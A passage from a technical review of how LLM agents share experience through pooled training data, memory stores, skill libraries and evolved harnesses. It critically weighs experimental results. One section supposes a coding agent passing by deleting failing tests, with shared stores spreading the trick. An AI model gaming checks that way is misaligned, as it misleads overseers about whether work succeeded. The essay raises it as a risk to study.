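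Both the Gensyn and the Liu experiments used problems that a model answers in a single response. A coding agent's trajectory might contain forty commands and thousands of tokens, so its importance weight would be a product of far more terms. These results therefore probably understate the problem for agents.

### Does more data have to help?

It is tempting to think that pooling must help, whatever the details. The argument goes like this:

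1. An agent learns better from more data.
2. A peer's trajectories are data about the agent's own task.
3. Training can give useless data little weight, so extra data does no harm.
4. Therefore agents that pool their trajectories learn better than agents that don't.

A peer's trajectories are data about the agent's own task only if the two have the same job. Christianos and colleagues' derivation assumes that each agent's reward depends on its own actions, and that if two agents swapped places, their rewards would swap too. Suppose one of the five coding agents reviews the others' fixes and earns its reward by finding faults. Training a bug-fixer on the reviewer's trajectories would teach it to review. Different rewards are easier to handle, because the learner can score a borrowed trajectory by its own standard, as the Gensyn models did, but rescoring doesn't help if the trajectory contains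 none of the actions the learner needs.

Having different roles can also slow training when several agents share a single set of weights. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) examines a system where some agents solve mathematics problems and others choose between the solutions. Training took 281 steps to reach 90% of its gain with one model in every role, and 109 steps with a separate model for each role. This comparison is rough because the two gains were measured against different reference points. Most of the delay came from how the loss divided the training signal between roles. Weighting each answer by the typical length of answers in its role cut the shared model's training from 281 steps to 136.

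Extra data can do harm, as in the experiments above, where naive pooling lowered the mathematics specialist's score by 11 points and left Schmitt and colleagues' agents worse off than with no memory. Importance weights and discard rules limit the damage, but they also suppress the solutions most worth borrowing, which are those the learner would almost never produce. Such a solution gets a weight close to zero, and a strict discard rule removes it altogether. The remaining data is mostly what the learner would have produced anyway. Imitating a peer's verified successes avoids this problem, but it gives up these corrections and relies entirely on the grader.

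Pooling gives each agent more data to train on without producing any new trajectories. If five agents make eight attempts each, pooling lets each agent train on all forty, which helps when attempts take a lot of time or compute. But agents that train on the same forty attempts become more alike, and so do the attempts they make next. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger model gave a narrower range of answers after pooling than after training alone. Christianos and colleagues' agents kept some of their differences because each had its own weights and its own bonus for varied behaviour. In the larger warehouse, they made two and a half times as many deliveries as agents with one common policy.

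## Shared stores of trajectories, lessons and skills

Agents can also learn from one another without training, by adding records from a shared store to their prompts. Because the weights stay fixed, agents running quite different models can use the same store, and nobody has to correct for differences between their policies. But an agent has to find the right record among thousands and then use it well.

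### Looking up the next five steps

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built a store of raw trajectories for a large and varied population of agents. The name comes from psychology, where transactive memory means that a group's members divide up what they remember and have ways of finding out who knows what.

An agent in the middle of a task doesn't need a whole trajectory. It needs to know what to do next. Kim and colleagues therefore file trajectories by situation. For every step *t* of a successful trajectory, the store holds a key, which is used only for searching, and a value, which is the text the reader gets:

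key = *f*(task description, the five steps before *t*, the observation at *t*)

value = the five steps from *t* onwards, beginning with the action at *t*

Here *f* is an embedding function, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

Suppose the fifth coding agent's trajectory is in such a store. At the step where it hit the missing-module error, the key covers its bug report, its last five commands and the error message, and the value starts with the command that builds `core`. Another agent, fixing a different bug, hits the same error. Its harness computes a key in the same way, finds the fifth agent's key close to it, and shows the agent the build command. A search by bug report alone would probably have missed this, because the two bugs are unrelated.

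Too much advice can distract an agent, so a separate language model call determines at each step whether the agent needs a new entry. If so, the harness collects the 20 entries with the closest keys, and a small program called a reranker chooses one to go into the prompt.

The reranker is included because a similar entry isn't always helpful. To train it, Kim and colleagues measured each entry's marginal utility, or how much it changes the outcome for the agent that reads it. They first had an agent attempt a training task without help, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then they returned to a random step of that attempt, added one retrieved entry to the prompt and let the agent finish from there. The label is the new score minus the old one, so it is 1 if the entry turned a failure into a success, −1 if it did the reverse and 0 if it changed nothing. Each label comes from a single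 rerun, so some reflect luck.

The reranker learns to predict these labels from 44 features, including the similarity of the texts, the length of the trajectory and the benchmark scores of the model that produced it.

### What the readers gained

Kim and colleagues tested the store in two environments. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a side table. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on working copies of shops, forums and other websites. Thirty-four language models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.6, both contributed trajectories and read them. A few other models only contributed, bringing the total to 35 contributors on ALFWorld and 37 on WebArena. No contributor had worked on the test tasks.

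| | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: steps | WebArena: success | WebArena: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Store, most similar entry | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Store, best of three rerankers | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

The gain is large on ALFWorld, but on WebArena it is only two more of the 88 test tasks, and it disappears with one of the three rerankers.

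Kim and colleagues found that agents gained about as much from reading what weaker agents did as from reading what stronger ones did. For each pair of contributor and reader, they compared the difference in general ability with the reader's improvement. The correlation was between 0.03 and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. With the best reranker on ALFWorld, the reader improved in 61% of the pairs. These figures are rough, because each model attempted only about eight of the 274 ALFWorld test tasks per run.

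Two modest models attempted the full test sets. With the store and no reranker, GPT-OSS 20B improved from 25.2% to 40.2% on ALFWorld, and Qwen3-32B from 38.0% to 54.7%. On WebArena, GPT-OSS 20B improved from 13.6% to 22.7%, and Qwen3-32B from 17.0% to 18.2%.

A larger store also helped. When Kim and colleagues cut the ALFWorld store to a tenth of its size and then enlarged it in stages, success rose each time. On WebArena, success dipped at half size and recovered to 20.9% at full size. They suspect that a medium-sized store returns plausible but unhelpful entries because it has too few good ones, though with 88 tasks the dip could also be due to chance.

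What the readers were learning is less clear. On ALFWorld, agents succeeded 59.9% of the time when they could only read entries from other types of household task, 63.1% with entries of the same type, and 64.6% with the whole store. So most of the gain doesn't depend on finding a solution to a similar task. Much of what an agent learns from an example is probably how to act in ALFWorld at all, for instance that it has to open a fridge before it can see what is inside. It could learn that from almost any competent trajectory, including its own.

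Even a stored solution to the exact task does not guarantee success. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 20B a store that contained solutions to the test tasks. Its success rate rose from 20.1% to 38.7% on ALFWorld and from 16.6% to 40.4% on WebArena, so it still failed about 60% of the tasks on each benchmark.

### Whose experience, and at what cost

All these gains are relative to agents with no memory. As with the coding agents' notebooks, the fair comparison is with agents that keep their own records, but Kim and colleagues did not test any. The omission matters more because Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B were partly reading their own trajectories when they read the ALFWorld store. Qwen3-32B had supplied 13.0% of the store's entries and GPT-OSS 20B 7.8%, while a model that the benchmark's creators had trained for ALFWorld had supplied 77.8%. Letting Qwen3-32B read only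 its own 11,264 entries would have shown how much the other contributors added.

One sign that variety matters is that the other 31 models supplied only 1.4% of the entries but 31.8% of those that agents retrieved, or 40.7% with the best reranker. Their entries often matched what agents were looking for, but we can't tell from this whether they were the ones that helped.

When only reading is counted, the two models also used 11% to 34% fewer tokens per solved task with the store, mostly because they solved more tasks. In three of the four tests, they read slightly more per attempt than before.

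Kim and colleagues' figures don't include the tokens used to fill the store. For ALFWorld, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B filled it by working through the 3,553 training tasks. If each model attempted every task once and used roughly 29,000 tokens per attempt, their average on the test without the store, filling it took about 200 million tokens. The store saved the models an average of about 30,000 tokens per solved task, so by this rough estimate it would take nearly 7,000 solved tasks to save as many tokens as were used to fill it.

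That estimate is pessimistic for agents in everyday use. The training tasks were run only to fill the store, whereas working agents produce trajectories anyway, and saving them takes almost no extra resources. The comparison should include the 200 million tokens if the agents were practising, but not if they were doing useful work, because isolated agents would have used the same tokens on it.

### Turning logs into lessons

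Raw steps are long and tied to one environment, so many stores hold distilled lessons instead. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite logs as structured lessons, each giving the type of problem, the goal, an outline of a solution and sometimes mistakes to avoid. The logs came from datasets with about 7,500 research and reasoning questions and about 3,000 programming traces. Tang and colleagues then gave the lessons to agents in two harnesses. Smolagents worked on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants, and OpenHands tried to fix the 300 real bugs in SWE-bench Lite.

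An agent with Agent KB tries each task twice. After the first try, two helper agents look up lessons, one for planning the task and one for correcting the errors it sees, and the agent tries again with their advice. With GPT-4.1 as the model, success on GAIA rose from 55.2% to 61.2%, but the baseline had only one try. Tang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed, which helps to separate the effect of the lessons from that of the extra try:

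| Setup on GAIA, with GPT-4.1 | Questions right, out of 165 |
|---|---|
| One try, no lessons | 91 |
| Two tries, nothing retrieved | 95 |
| Two tries, raw logs retrieved | 96 |
| Two tries, distilled lessons retrieved | 101 |

Distilling the logs accounted for only five more correct answers here, and the raw logs for only one. The full system corrected 25 of the baseline's errors and made 15 new ones, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The result is more convincing when the baseline can also retry the questions it got wrong. In that comparison, Agent KB raised success from 61.8% to 67.3% with GPT-4.1 and from 63.6% to 69.7% with Claude 3.7.

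On SWE-bench Lite, Tang and colleagues compared this two-try version with a single try for five models. With up to 50 steps per agent, o3-mini gained most, improving from 23.0% to 31.7%. But with a single try of up to 100 steps and no lessons, it reached 29.3%. The other four models did better with the longer single try than with Agent KB at 50 steps, although GPT-4.1 did so by only one bug. A developer with a fixed budget might do as well by letting the agent work longer.

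Tang and colleagues did not test agents that used only lessons from their own logs. The experiment therefore supports distillation, but it can't separate the benefit of collective learning from that of having any memory. The main result of *Smarter Together* (Tablan, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation. The paper's store for coding agents, Spark, is modelled on the forums where human developers exchange advice. With Spark's recommendations, an open model with 30 billion parameters matched the code quality of a much larger one. This result measures the benefit of good advice, but not whether the advice has to come from other agents.

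### Rewriting skills every night

A store can also improve its entries as more agents use them. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected the sessions of eight simulated users over six days, all using Qwen3-Max. Each night the system grouped the day's sessions by the skill they had used. If a skill worked for one user and failed for another, comparing the two sessions could show where it went wrong. An agent read each group and revised the skill, wrote a new one or made no change. The system ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and kept the new version only if it did better.

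Ma and colleagues argue that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a quirk of one case. If so, this is where a group should have a real advantage. They report results for four kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
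| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The gains on day 2 came after the system accepted new skills, which were mundane. One was to check that an input file exists before reading it. The later gains are doubtful. The search and retrieval score rose to 34.6% on day 4, and the safety and alignment score rose to 32.0% on day 5, but Ma and colleagues' log lists no new skill for the night before either rise. The system had retested its existing skills and obtained a higher score. Because it always carried the best result forward, a lucky score stayed in the table and looked like progress.

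The experiment also had no group of eight users with private skills, so it doesn't test the argument about single users. All six days drew on the same 60 benchmark tasks, so a skill could help with the task it came from, as a private notebook would have. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that validating the skills uses extra tokens, but they leave these out of the comparison with day 1.

The kind of lesson seems to matter more than the number of users. In a smaller test with three queries, one round of rewriting raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had not known the required location or format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

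### Borrowed lessons against an agent's own

Two studies report enough to compare an agent's own lessons with another agent's. In *SkillX* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026), the model GLM-4.6 attempted each training task four times and distilled skills from its successes, ranging from plans for whole tasks to notes on single tools. It then merged duplicates, discarded skills that referred to tools that don't exist, and practised with tools it had rarely used or often failed with. The researchers gave the finished library to other models, and also let two of those models build their own libraries. They tested the models on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through hundreds of functions, and BFCL-v3, which tests tool use over several turns.

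*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tests a store of lessons for answering questions about documents, charts, diagrams and other images. The store is a tree, with lessons from single questions at the leaves and general rules on the branches, and a lesson can include the part of an image it refers to. One system filled the store by working through 1,000 questions. Zeng and colleagues then froze the store and tested it on 4,538 other questions from eleven benchmarks, with one attempt each. They used two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek's, and changed either the harness or the model in the transfer tests.

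The table shows success rates for Wang and colleagues' models and average scores over the eleven benchmarks for Zeng and colleagues' systems.

| Agent and test | No memory | Own lessons | Another agent's lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3.2, BFCL-v3 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 67.2 |
| Wang and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3.2, AppWorld | 61.9 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Wang and colleagues: GPT-4.1, BFCL-v3 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 60.0 |
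| Wang and colleagues: GPT-4.1, AppWorld | 66.4 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues: DeepSeek harness with Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues: Codex with Gemma4-31B | 44.0 | 48.2 | 47.2 |

Both kinds of lesson beat no memory in all six rows, but another agent's lessons beat the agent's own in only two. Most of the differences between the two kinds are about a point, so this evidence suggests that a borrowed store is roughly as good as a private one. The main argument for sharing is therefore that it saves work. The DeepSeek harness got its gain without working through 1,000 questions of its own, and many other systems could do the same. Neither group measured this saving at matched cost.

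The exception is GPT-4.1 on BFCL-v3, which scored nine points higher with skills written by GLM-4.6 than with its own. Without any memory, GLM-4.6 scored 76.7% on this benchmark and GPT-4.1 scored 49.7%. An agent can only distil skills from what it manages to do, so it makes sense that a much better agent had more to teach. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also trailed GLM-4.6 on this benchmark, and it did slightly better with its own skills.

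In a similar case from Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek harness scored 52.4% without memory on ParseBench, a test of reading documents. It scored only 53.6% with its own lessons, but 65.7% with lessons from another agent, Codex. This is the best evidence of collective learning in any of these experiments, though it comes from one benchmark out of eleven.

They also tested whether a store improves when a second harness adds to it. One harness filled the store from 1,000 questions, the other extended it with 1,000 more, and the first then used the extended store. The average score rose by 2.1 points when Codex was the first harness and by 3.2 points when the DeepSeek harness was. But the extended store drew on twice as many questions, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test a harness that extended its own store by the same amount. The ParseBench scores suggest that the source of the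 lessons mattered as well as their number. The DeepSeek harness gained 13.6 points after Codex extended its store, while Codex lost 4.5 points after the DeepSeek harness extended its store.

Using such a store can also take a lot of tokens. With the DeepSeek harness and Qwen3.8-27B, the memory system ran on a small, cheap model but processed nearly twice as many tokens as the agent had used without memory. The agent without memory got one attempt and no extra tokens to compensate.

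A poorly matched store can make an agent perform worse. Zeng and colleagues also tested Agent KB, filled from the same 1,000 questions, and agents using it averaged 0.5 to 3.6 points below agents without memory in all four combinations of harness and model. That may be partly because the tests allowed a single attempt and used questions about images, which Tang and colleagues did not design it for. But three earlier methods of reusing experience also never beat an agent without memory in *Evo-Harness* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 on five benchmarks.

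### A million skills, mostly from people

Outside the laboratory, the most widely used shared stores hold skills in the Agent Skills standard, a folder format that Anthropic introduced and the Agentic AI Foundation took over in October 2026. More than 70 agent platforms support it, and people have published over a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Jones's *Agent Skills*. An earlier post, Vercel's *Skills Night*, counted 69,000 skills and two million installations.

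These numbers show that agents can exchange skills on a huge scale, but not that agents learn from one another, because most of the knowledge comes from people. Jones describes the standard as a way for people to package what they know about their work, and Anthropic's *How Vercel built an ecosystem on the open skills standard* reports that people who aren't developers wrote some of the most popular skills. An installation also shows that somebody wanted a skill, but not whether it improved an agent's work.

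Some skills come only partly from agents' experience. Jones describes a company, BetterFutureLabs, whose engineers update their code-review skill whenever a review catches a recurring problem that the skill had missed, so the agents' failure prompts a lesson that a person writes. *SkillNet* (2026) describes a library of skills that language models write from agents' logs, public code, ordinary documents and users' requests. The library also grows through internet resources, in-house development and community contributions. Only the skills made from the logs clearly come from agents' experience.

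Skills and lessons may still be better when people write them. On the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, curated skills helped a great deal, but skills that models generated for themselves did not. Tang and colleagues found a smaller gap when a model could draw on thousands of logs. Lessons written by three computer science students led to 127 correct answers on GAIA, compared with 124 for automatically generated lessons. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Lite, where the students' lessons scored 55.7% and the automatic ones 51.0%.

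### Keeping whatever the checker approves

Stores built from agents' attempts share the weak premise that an entry is worth keeping because a checker marked the attempt as successful. Kim and colleagues store a trajectory only if the benchmark counts it as a success, and Wang and colleagues distil skills only from successful attempts. In SkillClaw, Qwen3-Max both rewrites the skills and judges whether the new version did better.

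A successful attempt can contain bad steps. An agent that opens three wrong cupboards before it finds the apple still completes the task, and the store will include the detour in what it gives other agents. Kim and colleagues' reranker partly corrects for this on ALFWorld by giving lower scores to entries from longer trajectories. Checkers also accept attempts that succeeded by luck, as the retested skills in SkillClaw show. They discard most failures, even though a record of what didn't work could spare other agents the same search.

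The more serious problem is a checker that an agent can fool. If one of the coding agents deletes the failing tests, the store records a success, and the next agent with a failing test may retrieve that record. Measuring marginal utility doesn't help, because the same checker supplies the scores. An agent that was failing reads the entry, deletes its tests and passes. The entry then gets a label of 1, and the reranker learns to recommend similar entries.

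## Agents that combine each other's tools and code changes

A harness is a program, so an agent that can write code can also rewrite its own harness. The agent can build a lesson into its tools instead of looking it up each time, and every later version of the agent will have it. When several agents do this separately, they end up with different improvements.

Recombination means combining discoveries that agents made separately into one better agent. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The agent in that paper ran commands through a tool that hung when a command printed a lot of text and didn't report the exit code, the number that tells whether a command failed. One descendant of the agent reported the exit code but still hung on 100,000 lines of output, while another returned all the lines but no exit code.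 An agent that combined the two changes returned both the full output and the exit code.

Copying the whole of the best agent would have kept only one of the fixes. Likewise, if the fifth coding agent has a script that builds `core` and the third has one that reruns only failed tests, copying the fifth agent gives everyone the build script, but the third loses its test script.

### Lineages that never meet

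Many systems that evolve agents follow the design in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which keeps an archive of working agents. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, and the parent edits a copy of its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child and adds it to the archive if it works. Each child has only one parent, so it inherits what its ancestors discovered but not what its cousins discovered. This is known as lineage isolation.

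Most branches of such a tree don't lead to the best program. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs in which language models evolved programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. Each run had 100 steps, but the chain from the starting program to the best one had a median length of only six on the mathematical problems and four on the contests. That alone doesn't show that isolating branches from each other loses useful ideas, because the abandoned branches may have contained only bad ones.

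### How Group-Evolving Agents works

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, kept the archive but replaced the single parent with a group of two. Each iteration has six steps:

1. The system selects two parents from the archive, favouring agents that perform well and solve unusual combinations of tasks.
2. For each parent, it collects the code changes that the agent's harness has been through, the agent's attempt at a randomly chosen task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test outcome.
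3. It pools the two sets of records and shows the whole pool to both parents.
4. Each parent reflects on the pool. In practice, a language model reads the records and writes directions for changing that agent's workflow, tools or instructions.
5. Each parent turns its directions into a patch for its own code, which produces two children.
6. The system tests the children on coding tasks and archives those that compile and can do basic coding.

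Each parent reads about the other's patch before writing its own, and has to reconcile any conflicting changes as it writes, since no program merges the parents' files.

The selection in step 1 uses a score:

score = α × √novelty

Here α is the agent's performance on coding tasks, and novelty is its average distance from the four agents in the archive closest to it. The distance between two agents is 1 − *c*/√(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of tasks each agent solves and *c* is the number of tasks both solve.

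Suppose an agent solves four out of ten tasks, and so does each of its four nearest neighbours. Two of the neighbours share three solved tasks with it, so their distance from it is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The other two share two, so their distance is 0.5. The agent's novelty is the average, 0.375, and its score is 0.4 × √0.375 = 0.24. A stronger agent solves five tasks, as does each of its neighbours, and it shares four solved tasks with each of them. Its novelty is 0.2 and its score is 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.22, so the weaker agent ranks higher.

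The score uses the square root of novelty, which limits novelty's influence: an agent with half the success rate of another needs four times the novelty to match its score. But the score depends only on which tasks an agent solves, not how it solves them. If four other agents solve exactly the same tasks as an agent, its novelty and score are both zero, even if it has the best tools in the archive.

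Some preference for unusual agents makes sense because nearly identical agents have little to share with each other. *Organon* (2026) describes an AI agent that revised its own method of searching for programs. On one contest problem, the agent noted that merging near-identical programs gained nothing. On another, it listed the strongest changes from branches outside the parent's ancestry so it could add them.

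### What pooling added

Weng and colleagues compared their system with isolated lineages in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The isolated system ran for twice as many iterations but produced only one child in each, so both systems evolved 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot.

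| | Isolated lineages | Pooled experience |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, worst of the five best agents | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified | 9 | 17 |
| Useful tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Iterations needed to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

These scores date from early 2026, and later systems have passed them. By August, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had reached 96.9% on Polyglot. The pooled system improved from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but Weng and colleagues switched both it and the isolated lineages from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. The switch makes the rise within each run hard to interpret, so the gap between the two systems is more informative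 than either score.

The tool counts are the most direct evidence that discoveries are lost when agents develop in isolation. Weng and colleagues identified nine changes to the agents' tools that had improved them. The best isolated agent lacked four of these changes, although other branches of its family tree had explored all four. In the system where agents pooled their discoveries, five of the best agent's eight tools came from different parents.

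The ancestor counts are weaker evidence, because having two parents raises the number almost automatically. A lineage that starts with one agent and adds one parent in each of the next eight generations has nine ancestors, while one that adds two parents per generation has 17. The count shows that agents read more widely, but it isn't evidence that the reading helped them.

To test repair, Weng and colleagues planted a bug in an agent's harness and grouped the agent with a healthy one from its original parent group. In five trials, the pair fixed the bug in one or two iterations, while a faulty agent working alone needed four to six. But each iteration of the pair evolves two agents, so the pair evolved about 2.8 agents on average, compared with 5 for the agent working alone. The healthy partner had a working version of the broken code, so the test shows that agents can usefully copy a repair,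 but it involves no recombination. An operator could also have fixed the bug by restoring an older version of the faulty agent.

### Equal numbers of agents, unequal reading

Under the matched-cost criterion, the two systems should have used the same total number of tokens. Weng and colleagues used the same models and the same number of agents in both systems, but did not report the tokens used for reflection, when a pooled agent reads two agents' records and an isolated agent reads only its own.

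Reading one more log per agent probably adds little to the total cost. Weng and colleagues estimate that a full run on SWE-bench Verified costs about $13,000 with either system, and most of that is for testing agents. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs $120 with Haiku and $370 with Sonnet, so testing 40 agents with Haiku and 20 with Sonnet costs $12,200. The extra tokens would matter for larger groups, since ten agents that each read all ten records read 100 in total per iteration, while ten isolated agents read ten.

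A bigger problem is that the longer prompt shows a pooled agent two failed attempts, and perhaps any second failure would have helped, including one of its own. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. Their system can improve an agent by comparing its attempts at several tasks, or by comparing its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. In the second case, the agent has to work out what the other did better and adapt that to its own code, since the system doesn't copy code between agents.

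With 200 task evaluations each, the full system scored 93.2% on a 60-task version of Polyglot, while a system with isolated lineages scored 77.9%. Without comparisons across lineages, the full system scored 74.6%, so an agent's own extra attempts did not make up for the loss of other agents' attempts. Without comparisons among an agent's own attempts, it scored 79.7%, about one task better than the isolated system. Either the two kinds of evidence work only in combination, or the full system had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeats.

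Weng and colleagues report no repeated runs either, so chance might account for part of their gap. Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times with another model, and on each of three benchmarks the runs finished within about three points of one another. If Weng and colleagues' runs varied as little, chance would not explain a gap of 14 or 20 points. A better comparison would run each method several times on the same token budget. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports one, with five complete runs for each method and a common limit of about 146 million tokens.

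Another problem is that the two headline scores on SWE-bench Verified, 71.0% and 56.7%, may come from different sets of tasks. The benchmark has 500 tasks, but to save money Weng and colleagues tested most agents on only 60 and ran just the top two on the full set. A score of 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 tasks but no whole number out of 60, while 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 but no whole number out of 500. The scores for the worst of the five best agents, 58.3% and 45.0%, both fit 60 tasks and are 13 points apart, so most of the advantage probably doesn't depend on the difference in tasks. On Polyglot, both scores fit 60 tasks, which would include the ten that the agents evolved on.

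Evolving a harness may be a poor use of tokens. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Without access to the tests, a harness evolved over five rounds averaged 67.4% across three models. Letting the model choose among five separate attempts with the original harness gave 72.3%. On long games, however, evolution beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. The experiment did not involve recombination, and a developer can reuse an evolved harness on later tasks, whereas repeated attempts use the same number of tokens every time. Still, Weng and colleagues' comparison did not include a group of agents that spent $13,000 on extra attempts.

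### Joining changes or keeping the best agent

Even if sharing beats isolation, copying the best agent might work as well as recombination and be much simpler. Ren and colleagues compared the two. In each round, their system writes seven modifications of the same parent. A model then reads the seven programs and combines compatible changes from them into one new agent. Simple automatic checks reject an agent that doesn't run, but the system never tests how well its agents solve tasks. For comparison, other versions of the system keep one of the seven programs whole.

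| How the system makes the next agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Join changes from several children | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Keep the child that a model judges best | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Keep the child with the best test score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

Keeping the child with the best test score worked best on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that supplied those scores, but joining worked best on the two benchmarks that the agents had not seen. This may be partly because joining never uses test scores, so the agents can't adapt too closely to the tests. But joining also beat the version in which a model picked one child without tests, so the joining itself seems to help. The gaps between joining and choosing by test score are small, at about two tasks on SWE-bench Verified and four on Polyglot. The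 scores for joining are also averages over three runs, while each version that kept a single child ran once.

Joining doesn't always produce a better agent than the best child in the round. In one run, the first joined agent solved 81.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the best of the seven children from the same round solved 83.3% and another solved 3.3%. The system doesn't test the children, so it couldn't identify the best one, but skipping the tests saves tokens. A full run used about 80 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its agents on tasks. Noisy test scores can also lead to poor choices. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that typical evaluations vary so much that automated searches chose worse harnesses than a simple majority vote.

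Agents can also build on each other's code without a system that tells them to. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng et al., 2026) lets four agents work on the same problem with access to all earlier attempts, notes and skills. On a task to make a program run as fast as possible, one agent reduced the running time to 1,350 processor cycles, and four sharing agents reduced it to 1,103. Four sharing agents also beat the best of four independent runs on all three problems where both were tested. But on the speed task, the sharing agents made 596 attempts, while the single agent stopped after 56. Four independent agents that stopped at about the same point would have made about 224 attempts in total, so the sharing agents probably had more attempts than the independent ones.

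In that experiment, 36% of attempts started from another agent's code, and those attempts produced 66% of the new records. Recombination could explain this, but so could copying. Agents choose what to build on, and an agent that starts from the current best version is more likely to set a record, no matter who wrote that version.

### Agents that see their rivals' code

In all these systems, a developer arranged for useful discoveries to reach other agents. It is less clear whether agents make good use of each other's code when they simply have access to it. In *CATArena* (2026), Fu, Ding and colleagues had coding agents write programs that play games such as gomoku and poker or solve algorithm problems quickly. After each round, every agent received the results, the logs and the code of all its rivals, then revised its own program.

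To isolate the effect of seeing rivals' code, Fu and colleagues also ran the second round with each agent seeing only its own logs, for six models on gomoku and the algorithm problems. In seven of the twelve cases, the agent did worse with its rivals' code than without it. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.48 on gomoku with only its own logs and 0.02 when it could also read its rivals' code.

Fu and colleagues count only three cases in which learning from rivals worked, two with Claude and one with Qwen. Claude scored 0.95 on gomoku with its rivals' code and 0.52 without it. In four other cases, an agent improved by reflecting on its own work alone, and in the remaining five neither method helped. They conclude that most of the models rely mainly on self-reflection and often treat other agents' code as noise. The evidence that the models rely mainly on self-reflection is thin, because it worked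 in only one more case than learning from rivals. There is clearer evidence that the agents made poor use of their rivals' code. Some ignored it, and in poker Doubao and DeepSeek dropped their own strategies and copied a rival's instead of combining the two.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Fu and colleagues ran the main experiments once. When they repeated the first two rounds four times, an agent's rank typically shifted by about one place.

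CATArena's results are compatible with Weng and colleagues', because the two experiments treat failed attempts differently. An agent in CATArena submits one program per round, and if it borrows badly, its score drops. Weng and colleagues' system tries borrowing dozens of times, keeps every working agent in the archive and reports the best, so a few successes are enough to raise the reported score even if most attempts fail.

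## Why copying can leave a group no better off

Most of the models in CATArena borrowed badly from their rivals' code, so their small gains are unsurprising. But a group can gain nothing from copying even when each member copies only because doing so benefits it. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed how this happens in an invented species called the snerdwump.

Rogers accepted that copying spares the copier the effort and risk of learning for itself, but he argued that this does not have to benefit the group. A rat that copies an elder's diet, for example, is much less likely to eat poison than one that tries unfamiliar foods. Many researchers had assumed that if natural selection produced the capacity to learn from others, that capacity must leave a species better off.

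### Rogers's argument

Later authors, among them McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, simplify the payoffs by treating a wrong behaviour as worth nothing. With that change, Rogers's model rests on five assumptions:

1. In each generation, every individual settles on one behaviour, and only one behaviour is right for the current environment. The right one is worth *b*.
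2. An individual that learns alone always finds the right behaviour, at a cost of *c* in time, energy or danger. It earns *b* − *c*, whatever the others do.
3. An individual that copies does what a random member of the previous generation did. Copying is free.
4. Between one generation and the next, the environment changes with probability *u*, and the old behaviour is then wrong.
5. Individuals that earn more have more offspring, and offspring learn in the same way as their parents. Whichever way of learning earns more therefore becomes more common.

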